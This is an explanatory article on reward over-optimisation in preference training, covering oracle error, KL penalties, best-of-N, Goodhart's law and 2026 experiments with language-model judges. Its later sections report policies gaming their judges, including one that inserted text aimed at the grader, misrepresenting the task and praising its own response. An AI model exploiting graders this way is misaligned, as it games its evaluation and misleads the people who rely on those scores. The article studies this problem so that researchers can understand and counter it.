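# How online policies exploit preference oracles, and how oracle quality limits online alignment

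## What are a preference oracle, a reward model and an online policy?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text, and usually also a round of fine-tuning on example answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT. Comparisons are useful because tone, caution and helpfulness are hard to define, and a person who could not write the ideal answer can often still say which of two answers is better.

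Nobody can collect a careful human judgement on every response that training produces, so developers rely on hired raters, a model fitted to the raters' choices, or a language model prompted to grade. All of these stand-ins make mistakes. If training optimises heavily for a stand-in's scores, the scores can rise while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. The risk is different when the model being trained also generates the responses being judged, because every change to the model then changes what the stand-in has to judge.

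In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the *policy*. For a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. The *base policy*, π_base, is the same model before preference training. A *preference oracle* is any source that training can query for a label of which of two responses is better, whether or not the label is accurate. The *true reward*, r*, is the quality that the designers want, which nobody observes directly. Training optimises the *proxy reward*, r̂, an imperfect estimate of r*.

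### One round of training

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple procedure. The training program draws a prompt from a fixed collection; in the paper's example, it asks for places to visit in Paris. The current policy generates two responses, one recommending Notre-Dame and the other advising the user to avoid Paris and visit the countryside. The oracle, here a larger language model prompted to imitate a human rater, picks the better response. The program then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the next round starts from the changed policy.

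In their experiments, Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-XS, an extra-small Google model, as the policy and PaLM 2-L, a large model of the same family, as the oracle. Each update used a batch of 128. They queried the oracle with the two responses in both orders and averaged the scores to avoid position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. They also simplified the update by treating the responses and the label as fixed data, although both depend on the policy's parameters. The update therefore improves the policy on the current pair without accounting for how the change will alter later pairs.

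### How a reward model turns comparisons into scores

Querying a person for every pair would cost too much, and the usual economy is a *reward model*: a model trained on a limited set of comparisons that can then score any response. To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and sets

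P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model that has already learned to follow instructions and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the whole response into a single number. They then choose the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. As Lambert sets out, this means minimising the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each pair. A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.05 when the chosen response scores three points higher than the rejected one, and rises to about 3.05 when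 it scores three points lower. Developers commonly go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the reward model learns differences in reward, not absolute levels. Adding ten points to every response's score leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, therefore recommends either fixing the zero point by convention or reading the scores only as comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) fixes the zero point by shifting each reward model's scores so that the base policy's responses average zero, which makes it possible to plot different reward models on one graph.

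The basic Bradley-Terry model also assumes that all raters share one set of hidden scores and that their choices differ only by chance. Researchers have proposed richer models of how people choose, but *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that a better model still leaves some gap between assumed and actual preferences.

### The training objective and its solution

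With a proxy reward in hand, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The first term is the expected proxy reward, which is the average score over prompts x and the responses y that the policy generates for them. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the base policy rarely gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the KL weight β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat.

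Training penalizes divergence from the starting policy. A policy that stays close to its starting point has largely kept its earlier abilities, and it has less opportunity to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to one. The best policy is the base policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by β. If the base policy gives two responses equally often and one scores a point higher, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero whatever its score. The true reward r* does not appear in the formula.

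Nobody can compute this solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards it in small steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the sum by rearranging the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy: r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the labels without building a separate reward model.

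### Best-of-N

The simplest way to optimise against a proxy reward changes no parameters at all. Best-of-N draws N responses from the base policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The procedure as a whole still behaves like a new policy, and its divergence from the base policy has a standard value:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula above comes from ranking each response by the share u of base-policy responses that score no higher. For a single draw from the base policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The largest u among N draws has density N·u^(N−1), and the formula is the average logarithm of its ratio to the single-draw density. For N = 1,000 it gives 5.9 nats, so a typical selected response is about 370 times as likely under best-of-N as under the base policy. The value grows slowly after that, reaching only about 10 nats at N =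 60,000, the largest N that Gao and colleagues used.

Many papers, theirs included, treat the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way. For example, suppose the base policy outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward is higher for 1. With large N, best-of-N almost always returns 1. The true divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. The error comes from repeated samples. If no single response has a probability above δ, the formula is nearly exact as long as N²δ is much smaller than 1. This is a reasonable assumption for long free-form answers, where the same text rarely comes up twice,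 but not for yes-or-no questions.

### What people want, what they label, what the model fits

Researchers in this field use "human preferences" interchangeably for three things that can differ: what people would want on reflection, the labels raters actually give, and the scores of a model fitted to those labels.

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several possible targets for an AI system, including instructions, intentions, preferences and values. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) tabulates his scheme and contrasts revealed preferences, which a person's behaviour shows, with informed preferences, which the person would have if rational and well informed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that revealed preferences are not enough, since someone may, for example, click on a link without benefiting from it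 or endorsing the choice afterwards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so even a sound preference is evidence about those values and should not itself be the target.

Labels also introduce distortions, partly because raters have to answer even when they have no view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people gave answers without holding opinions, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. Raters may also interpret a question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive, even if each is perfectly consistent. In an analysis of two datasets of human ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority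 verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters can therefore change many labels, though the analysis doesn't show which verdict was right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when one response is clearly better, the label probably does reflect a stable preference.

A reward model is fitted to a comparatively small amount of human feedback and can then score any response. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) treats it as an annotator in its own right. Its scores for responses that no rater saw are extrapolations, and these scores steer the policy. A *judge model*, which is a language model prompted or trained to grade, can replace the reward model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, learns to write experiment plans for alignment research. Haiku 4.5 also serves as the proxy reward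 model, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stands in for the expert who gives the proxy feedback.

Experiments on over-optimisation usually make a similar substitution. Gao and colleagues treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth, or *gold oracle*, had it label pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxies on the labels. Researchers can then measure how far a proxy differs from the oracle, but the experiment doesn't measure how far the oracle's labels differ from what people would want on reflection.

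### Online and offline data

In *offline training*, all the comparisons exist before training starts. A language model, often a different one from the policy, generates the responses, and an oracle labels them. The dataset then stays fixed while the policy changes.

*Online training* takes its pairs from the current policy. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, write the probability of encountering a particular comparison as

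d(x, y1, y2) = μ(x) · π(y1 | x) · π(y2 | x),

where μ is the fixed distribution of prompts. The policy enters twice, once for each response. Suppose the base policy gives a certain kind of answer, say one that opens by flattering the user, 1% of the time. About 2% of the pairs will contain such an answer. If training raises its frequency to 50%, it will turn up in 75% of the pairs. In an offline dataset drawn from the same base policy the figure would still be 2% on the last day of training. Whatever opinion the oracle has of flattering openings, online training consults that opinion far more often as the policy changes. Li and colleagues distinguish the oracle that training can query from an ideal one that it cannot, and warn that this loop can amplify the difference between them.

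The main online methods differ in how they use the oracle. In reinforcement learning on a reward model, the current policy generates responses, r̂ scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability toward the higher-scoring ones. Online DPO has an oracle label new pairs of responses from the current policy, then applies the DPO update to them, as in the Paris example. Best-of-N is the limiting case because the policy never changes, and the only optimisation is selecting the new response that the oracle scores highest.

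A method can also be online in one respect and offline in another. In standard RLHF, the current policy generates the responses, but the reward model is trained on comparisons that raters made earlier, using responses from an earlier model. Guo and colleagues point out that a reward model therefore does not fully remove the mismatch between old data and new policy. The mismatch moves from the policy's training data to the reward model's, and it grows as the policy's responses become less like those the reward model was trained on. *Coverage* refers to how well the older responses represent the new ones.

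## Why does an online policy drift toward the oracle's mistakes?

The formula for the trained policy contains the proxy reward but not the true one, so any gap between the two passes straight into the policy. Call this gap the error:

r̂(x, y) = r*(x, y) + error(x, y).

The error is positive when the oracle overrates a response and negative when it underrates one. Putting the sum into the formula gives

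π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(r*(x, y)/β) · exp(error(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Training therefore multiplies each response's base probability by a factor for quality and a factor for error. One point of overrating raises a response's probability as much as one point of real quality. Lowering β raises both factors to the same power, so it strengthens selection for error along with selection for quality.

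### An illustration with three kinds of response

Suppose the base policy gives ordinary, good and flawed responses to some prompt. A flawed response might be a confident answer that cites a source that doesn't exist. The oracle scores the ordinary and good responses correctly, but it gives the flawed ones the highest score even though they are worse than the ordinary ones.

| Response type | Base probability | True reward r* | Proxy reward r̂ | Error |
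|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed | 0.01 | −1 | 3 | +4 |

This oracle looks accurate at the start. On pairs from the base policy whose two responses are of different types, its accuracy is 89%, because only 11% of those pairs contain a flawed response. The table below shows the policies that the formula gives at three values of β. The row for perfect labels shows what training on r* would achieve at the same β.

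| | Base policy | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary responses | 90% | 82% | 67% | 16% |
| Share of good responses | 9% | 14% | 18% | 12% |
| Share of flawed responses | 1% | 4% | 15% | 72% |
| Mean proxy reward | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 2.28 |
| Mean true reward | 0.08 | 0.095 | 0.03 | −0.60 |
| Mean true reward with perfect labels | 0.08 | 0.135 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Pairwise accuracy on the policy's own pairs | 89% | 74% | 49% | 9% |

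At β = 2, both rewards have risen. At β = 1, the proxy reward has risen to five times its starting value, while the true reward has fallen to less than half of its starting value. At β = 0.5, the quality factor for a flawed response is 0.14, which alone would cut the frequency of such responses relative to ordinary ones to about a seventh, but the error factor is about 2,980. The product of the two factors makes flawed responses 403 times as common relative to ordinary ones as they were before training.

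The oracle's score for any given response stays the same throughout. Its accuracy falls to 9% only because the policy now produces mostly the kind of pair that the oracle gets wrong.

### When does the true reward fall?

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact expression for the change in true reward:

E_π[r*] − E_base[r*] = Cov_base(r*, w), where w(y) = exp(r̂(y)/β) / E_base[exp(r̂/β)].

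Here w(y) is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of response y. The average of r* under the trained policy equals the average of w · r* under the base policy. The average of w under the base policy is 1, because the trained probabilities add up to one. The change in average true reward is therefore E[w · r*] − E[w] · E[r*], which is the covariance of w and r* under the base policy. The identity holds for each prompt separately and for any distribution of rewards with finite averages. It assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the objective, which real training only approximates.

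True reward ends below its starting value exactly when this covariance is negative, meaning that the responses training upweights most tend to be the worse ones. When β is large, exp(r̂/β) is close to 1 + r̂/β, and the change in true reward is approximately Cov_base(r*, r̂)/β. Training with a large β therefore helps whenever the proxy and true rewards correlate positively across the base policy's responses, even if the oracle is badly wrong about a few of them. In the illustration this correlation is 0.40. As β shrinks, the highest-scoring responses dominate w, and in the limit the policy produces only those. The final true reward then depends on the true rewards of those few responses, which the overall correlation doesn't determine.

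Differentiating the identity with respect to 1/β shows that true reward starts to fall when the covariance between r* and r̂, measured on the trained policy's own responses, becomes negative. In the illustration, this happens at β ≈ 2.2, when flawed responses make up less than 4% of the output and the oracle still orders 76% of the policy's pairs correctly. Optimizing against an oracle can therefore reduce true reward even when the oracle is right about most pairs. As β decreases further, true reward drops below its starting value at β ≈ 1.3.

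The covariance involves only the base policy, so a developer with a gold oracle could estimate the outcome before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested such an estimator on a summarisation task and a safety task, and found that about 1,000 sampled responses per prompt were enough over most of the range of β. Small values of β needed more because a few high-scoring samples then dominate the average. They used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so the test shows that the estimator converges, but not that it can predict losses from a faulty proxy. A sample of 1,000 would probably miss a flaw that occurs once in 100,000 responses, and the estimate would then omit the response whose probability training multiplies most.

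### The loss compared with perfect labels

Proposition 3 of the same paper compares training on the proxy with training on the true reward at the same β. The true reward lost by using the proxy is the covariance, across base responses, between the true reward and w × (1 − error factor / average error factor). Here w is the multiplier that perfect labels would have produced, a response's error factor is exp(error/β), and the average is taken over the responses of the perfectly trained policy. If the oracle adds the same error to every response to a prompt, the ratio is always 1 and nothing is lost. The loss is large when poor responses have error factors far above average. In the illustration, the loss is 0.04 at β = 2, 0.18 at β = 1 and 1.03 at β = 0.5.

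Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the damage grows with the size of the error, and exponentially as β falls. The illustration shows the danger, but the proposition doesn't imply that every large error is harmful. The harm depends mostly on whether the large errors fall on bad responses. Suppose an oracle doubled every true reward. The error would then equal r*, and training at β = 1 would produce the policy that perfect labels give at β = 0.5. In the illustration, the true reward would be 0.42 instead of 0.21, so the "loss" would be negative.

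### Overrated and underrated responses

Overrating a response can do more damage than underrating it by the same amount. At β = 1, an error of +4 multiplies a response's weight by about 55, and an error of −4 divides it by about 55. An underrated response can lose only the share of the output it already had, while a large enough error in the other direction can take a response from 1% of the output to most of it.

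Suppose the oracle in the illustration scored flawed responses correctly but underrated good ones by four points. At β = 0.5, good responses would almost disappear and the mean true reward would settle at about 0, which is 0.42 lower than with perfect labels. The overrating error lowers the mean by 1.03, although the responses it affects are nine times rarer in the base policy than good ones.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) also regard overrating as the greater worry. Training moves toward high proxy reward, so it is unlikely to find a complex behaviour with high true reward but low proxy reward. In their example, an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They make an exception for simple behaviours that the proxy underrates. A policy may show these early in training, when everything seems to be going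 well, and then lose them as training optimises the proxy further.

### A flaw has to appear before training can reinforce it

Training can't raise a response's probability from zero, and it is slow to raise a very low one, because the oracle labels only responses that the policy generates. Suppose a flaw occurs once in 100,000 responses and each update uses 128 pairs of responses. The flaw then appears about once in every 390 updates, and the first 100 updates have a 77% chance of containing no example of it. When the flaw appears and wins its comparison, the update makes it slightly more likely, so the next example tends to come sooner.

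This kind of growth starts slowly and then speeds up. Skalse and colleagues cite two earlier studies of reinforcement learning in which the true reward rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A developer who watched only the first part of such a run would see no reason to stop training.

Language models also generalise between responses, so an update that favours a slightly longer answer makes other long answers more likely, including some the policy has never produced. Training can therefore approach an extreme flaw through milder versions of it. Researchers who trained policies against language-model judges have measured how much exposure to a flaw this takes.

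The base policy's probabilities also matter when the oracle gives two responses the same score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe evaluators as compressing many qualities into one score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same reward. They suggest that policies drift toward responses like the fabricated argument because they are an easier way to get a high score. Under the formula, two responses with equal scores keep the ratio they had in the base policy. If fabricated arguments were ten times as common as valid proofs before training, they still are afterward, and both become more frequent if both score well.

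### Labels without scores

An oracle that only picks a winner can pass on the same errors as one that gives scores, because under the Bradley-Terry model, win rates contain the same information as score differences. An oracle whose labels followed the illustration's proxy rewards would choose the flawed response over an ordinary one 95% of the time and over a good one 88% of the time. Given enough of these labels, a reward model or a DPO policy would reconstruct the gaps of three points and two points, including the oracle's error.

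Deterministic labels can make the problem worse. If the oracle always picks the same side of a pair, the training loss −log σ(z) keeps falling as the fitted score difference z grows, so no finite z minimises it. A slight but consistent preference then produces the same labels as a strong one, and only early stopping or another constraint on the fit limits how large z becomes.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of responses by score, which is enough to exploit the oracle's mistakes. In the illustration, it returns a flawed response whenever at least one of the N draws is flawed, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. Mean true reward rises to 0.52 at N = 17, much better than any value in the table for the proxy-trained policies, because the inflated score of 3 has no more effect than any other top score. Mean true reward then falls, reaching −0.27 at N = 100, where best-of-N returns a flawed response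 63% of the time.

Li and colleagues quantify how exposed a policy is to errors in binary labels. They allow the probability that one response beats the other to differ from the training oracle's by up to ρ on every pair. If the rewards implied by the policy differ by z, the loss is −log σ(z) with one label and −log σ(−z) with the other. These losses differ by |z|, so moving ρ of the probability to the label with the higher loss raises the expected loss by ρ|z|. The worst-case penalty is the average of ρ|z| over the policy's own pairs. It grows as the policy's implied rewards for the two responses move further apart, even if ρ stays the same. The penalty measures added training loss, not lost true reward, but it shows that a small bound on label error doesn't by itself limit the effect of those errors.

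### Random noise and systematic error

An accuracy figure alone doesn't distinguish random mistakes from those that depend on what the responses contain. Suppose raters choose the wrong response 30% of the time at random. With 100 independent labels on the same pair, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases. When the labels cover many different pairs, fitting a model to them does much of the same averaging. Random mistakes also shrink the gaps between fitted scores. If 10% of labels flip at random, a real gap of three points looks like a gap of about 1.8. The order of the scores stays the same, and the effect resembles training with a larger β.

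The oracle in the illustration is 89% accurate on base pairs, well above these raters' 70%, but its mistakes all involve the same kind of response. If a hundred labels compared a flawed response with an ordinary one, nearly all would favour the flawed one, and collecting more would only strengthen the wrong conclusion. For this reason, Li and colleagues argue that independent random label noise does not adequately model a faulty oracle. The causes of error they list include shifting labelling standards and biases toward stylistic features such as verbosity, neither of which cancels out with more labels.

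Gao and colleagues describe how a bias toward length could arise from sensible labels. Informative answers tend to be better and longer, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality and overrate long answers in general. Selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no more informative.

Random noise in preference labels averages out only if new labels keep being collected. A reward model trained on a limited set of labels fits chance patterns in them. If a phrase happened to appear in several winning responses, the model may score it too highly, and will do so every time the policy uses the phrase. The random noise has then become a fixed error in the reward model. An online method that obtains a new label for each new pair avoids this problem, though it still inherits the oracle's consistent mistakes.

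Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging the scores of n reward models brings the true reward toward the level that perfect labels would give, with an expected gap that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Halving the guaranteed gap thus takes four times as many models. The theorem assumes that each model's score for every response is correct on average across independent training runs, and the paper leaves systematic bias to future work. This assumption is demanding because reward models trained on labels from the same judge will share the judge's biases, and averaging their scores won't remove them.

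Systematic error can arise even when every label is correct. The paper describes a reward model trained only on comparisons within two separate groups of responses. For example, raters might compare helpful answers with each other and refusals with each other, but never a helpful answer with a refusal. Adding two points to every score in one group and subtracting two from every score in the other doesn't change the score differences within either group, so the training loss stays the same. At β = 1, this arbitrary shift would multiply the first group's frequency relative to the second by about 55. The same error could arise between answers that use web search and answers that don't, or between step-by-step reasoning and direct answers, if raters always judge them separately.

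Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude from this example that Bradley-Terry training captures only which response is better, not by how much, and they recommend collecting the strength of preferences as well. That conclusion is somewhat broader than the example supports. If comparisons link all the responses and choices vary by chance as the model assumes, win rates do show how much better one response is than another. The free shift between groups disappears once raters compare enough pairs that span the groups.

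### Two forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind this observation. Two of them, the regressional and the extremal, can arise from selection on an imperfect measure alone.

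In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Manheim and Garrabrant assume normally distributed noise and a selector who keeps everything above a threshold score. High scores are partly due to luck, so the selected items are on average worse than their scores suggest. If quality is also normally distributed, with the same variance as the noise, an item that scores two points above the mean is on average one point better than the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. But raising the threshold still raises the average quality of the selected items.

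The covariance identity gives the matching result for a trained policy. If the error is independent of r* across the base policy's responses, the error factor cancels, and true reward improves as much as it would with perfect labels at the same β. But the policy moves further from the base policy to achieve this improvement, because part of the movement fits noise. Independent error with thin tails therefore slows progress without reversing it. Heavy-tailed error can be much more harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the goal and the measure can then correlate negatively among the top scores.

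In the extremal form, the measure is accurate where people have checked it but goes wrong elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The measure may rest on a simplified relationship that fits the observed range well, like a straight line through a short stretch of a curve, and selection then moves to where the omitted terms matter. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its readings no longer predict damage as they did at lower speeds. Both cases can occur without randomness, but they require selection strong enough to leave the observed range. Unlike the regressional form, they allow true quality to fall as the score rises.

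A reward model is vulnerable to the extremal form because it is trained on data from earlier policies. Wang and colleagues describe optimisation as pushing the policy into regions that those data barely cover, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality. The illustration partly fits this form, because the proxy is exactly right on 99% of the base policy's responses and training moves the policy toward the remaining 1%.

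*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional and extremal forms to interpolation and extrapolation, respectively. It treats the regressional form as easier to handle because someone who knows how noisy the scores are can use Bayesian reasoning to discount them. This is consistent with Manheim and Garrabrant's view that the effect is unavoidable, because a uniform discount corrects the expectations without changing the ranking or the selection. Discounting changes the selection only if some scores are known to be noisier than others. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because data from the observed range may not reveal the change beyond it.

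Neither form requires the policy to intend to deceive the oracle. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "adversarial" only when another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies and warned that the patterns they had measured might not hold for models capable of them.

### Is any imperfect proxy safe to optimise?

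Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe regardless of how training proceeds. They call two reward functions *hackable* with respect to a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the functions are *unhackable*, and a policy change within the set that increases the expected proxy reward never reduces the expected true reward.

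In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the robot must either always or never clean a given room, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The two-room proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

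Their main theorem generalises this. If the policy set contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it, then an unhackable pair of rewards must rank all the policies in the set identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same value. For a single prompt, this follows because expected reward is a weighted sum of the response probabilities, with the rewards as weights. Near that policy, training could shift probability between responses in any direction. If neither reward is constant, some shift increases one expected reward and decreases the other, unless the proxy is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant.

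Considering only policies with nearly optimal proxy reward doesn't make an imperfect proxy unhackable, because that set of policies also contains an open set. The same is true of the set of policies within any fixed positive KL divergence of the base policy. A KL limit can still restrict how far the true reward falls.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues concluded that there is always a useful unhackable proxy, one that neither treats all policies alike nor copies the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the policies not all lie on one straight line when plotted by how often each takes each action. Along a line, a linear reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a proxy cannot ignore some differences between policies and keep others.

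Language models fall between these two results. A model's parameters can take a vast range of values, but it has far fewer parameters than possible responses. It therefore can't adjust the probability of every response independently, and the set of policies it can represent need not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show by example that some infinite policy sets without an open subset allow useful unhackable proxies and others don't, but they don't fully characterize which do. They also assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

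The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive and looks for one that separates reasonable proxies from those unrelated to the goal. Suppose the oracle in the illustration scored flawed responses at −0.5 instead of −1 and got everything else right. It would rank every pair correctly, but the proxy would still be hackable, because replacing a policy that gives only ordinary responses with one that gives 40% good and 60% flawed responses raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.1 and lowers the true reward from 0 to −0.2. Optimising the KL-regularised objective would never produce that change. Its multiplier w increases with r* under this oracle, so the covariance is positive and the true reward goes up at every β.

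*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relaxes the strict definition of unhackability by considering only two policies, the trained one and a reference policy. Unhackability then requires only that the proxy and the true reward don't rank those two in opposite orders. This condition is much easier to satisfy, but it doesn't establish what would happen if training continued.

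## What happens when the oracle is a language-model judge?

Developers rely on language-model judges to grade work that no rule can check, such as essays or open-ended advice. Experiments published in 2026 found that policies exploit these judges too. Unlike a standard reward model, a judge can reason at length about a response before grading it, but training still favours whatever the judge overrates. In one experiment, the policy also exploited the stronger model that the researchers used to check for exploitation.

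### Judges trained to imitate a stronger model

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed the design of Gao and colleagues with newer and larger models. The gold oracle was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasoned about each response before giving it a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, starting from Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold oracle's written reasoning and scores, then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold oracle's.

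Liu and colleagues started from three base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained them with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, here eight, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They trained for up to 1,200 steps and used the gold oracle to grade the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts during training.

Before any policy training, the fine-tuned judges agreed with the gold oracle about equally well. Liu and colleagues measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, up from 41.7 before fine-tuning, and the reasoning judges scored 85.9 at 4B and 89.3 at 8B. The 738 test responses came from the same existing dataset as the judges' training data, not from the policies that the judges would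 later grade.

The non-reasoning judges all failed in policy training. Most of the policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but by the end of training their gold scores had fallen sharply from their peak. With larger judges, gold scores fell later and usually peaked higher, but they still fell even with the 14B judge. Giving that judge marking criteria written by the gold oracle raised its agreement to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge, but the policies still over-optimised. Policies trained with a KL penalty also over-optimised, at every weight β that Liu and colleagues tried between 0.001 and 0.1.

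Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges showed the opposite pattern. Their gold scores rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly, along with the scores from their own judges. This would count as a success by the standard of Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### When the policy exploits the gold oracle

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the policy had stopped doing what users asked. Its responses contained text aimed at the grader, misrepresenting the task and claiming that the response was good. The gold oracle gave these responses high scores, even though its instructions told it to mark down any response written to manipulate the grade. Liu and colleagues had added that instruction after seeing similar outputs in pilot runs. They rewrote the instructions several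 more times to target the new strategy, without success.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, while Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2% on them, just below OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

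This result limits what any experiment with a model as gold oracle can establish. Writing r_gold for the gold oracle's score, the proxy's error splits into two parts:

r̂ − r* = (r̂ − r_gold) + (r_gold − r*).

Such an experiment measures only the first part, while training selects for the sum. A response that both the judge and the gold oracle overrate will look like a real improvement. Shared errors are likely when the judge has learned from the gold oracle's labels, as in this study and in that of Gao and colleagues. A falling gold score still shows that the policy is exploiting differences between the two oracles, but a rising score doesn't show that the responses are getting better unless someone also reads them or checks them another way.

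Liu and colleagues also trained an 8B reasoning judge by reinforcement learning alone, without copying the gold oracle's reasoning. Its agreement was 86.0, almost the same as that of the 4B judge that had copied it, yet its policies showed the usual fall in gold score. Judges that learned from shorter reasoning also produced policies that the gold oracle rated lower. These judges wrote an average of 200 and 43 tokens of reasoning, compared with 982 for the full-length judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold oracle's reasoning to be effective. The results would look the same, however, if judges that closely imitate the gold oracle inherit its blind spots, so that the same responses fool both. The experiments don't distinguish these explanations, though GPT-4.1's verdicts suggest that many language models share at least some of the blind spots.

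Other researchers also use models as gold oracles. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B to check hundreds of versions of smaller models that answer questions about images. Yao, Wang and colleagues describe it as a proxy for human judgement, not a perfect ground truth. In a chart-reading task, they also used it as a judge during training, so its verdicts there could not serve as an independent check.

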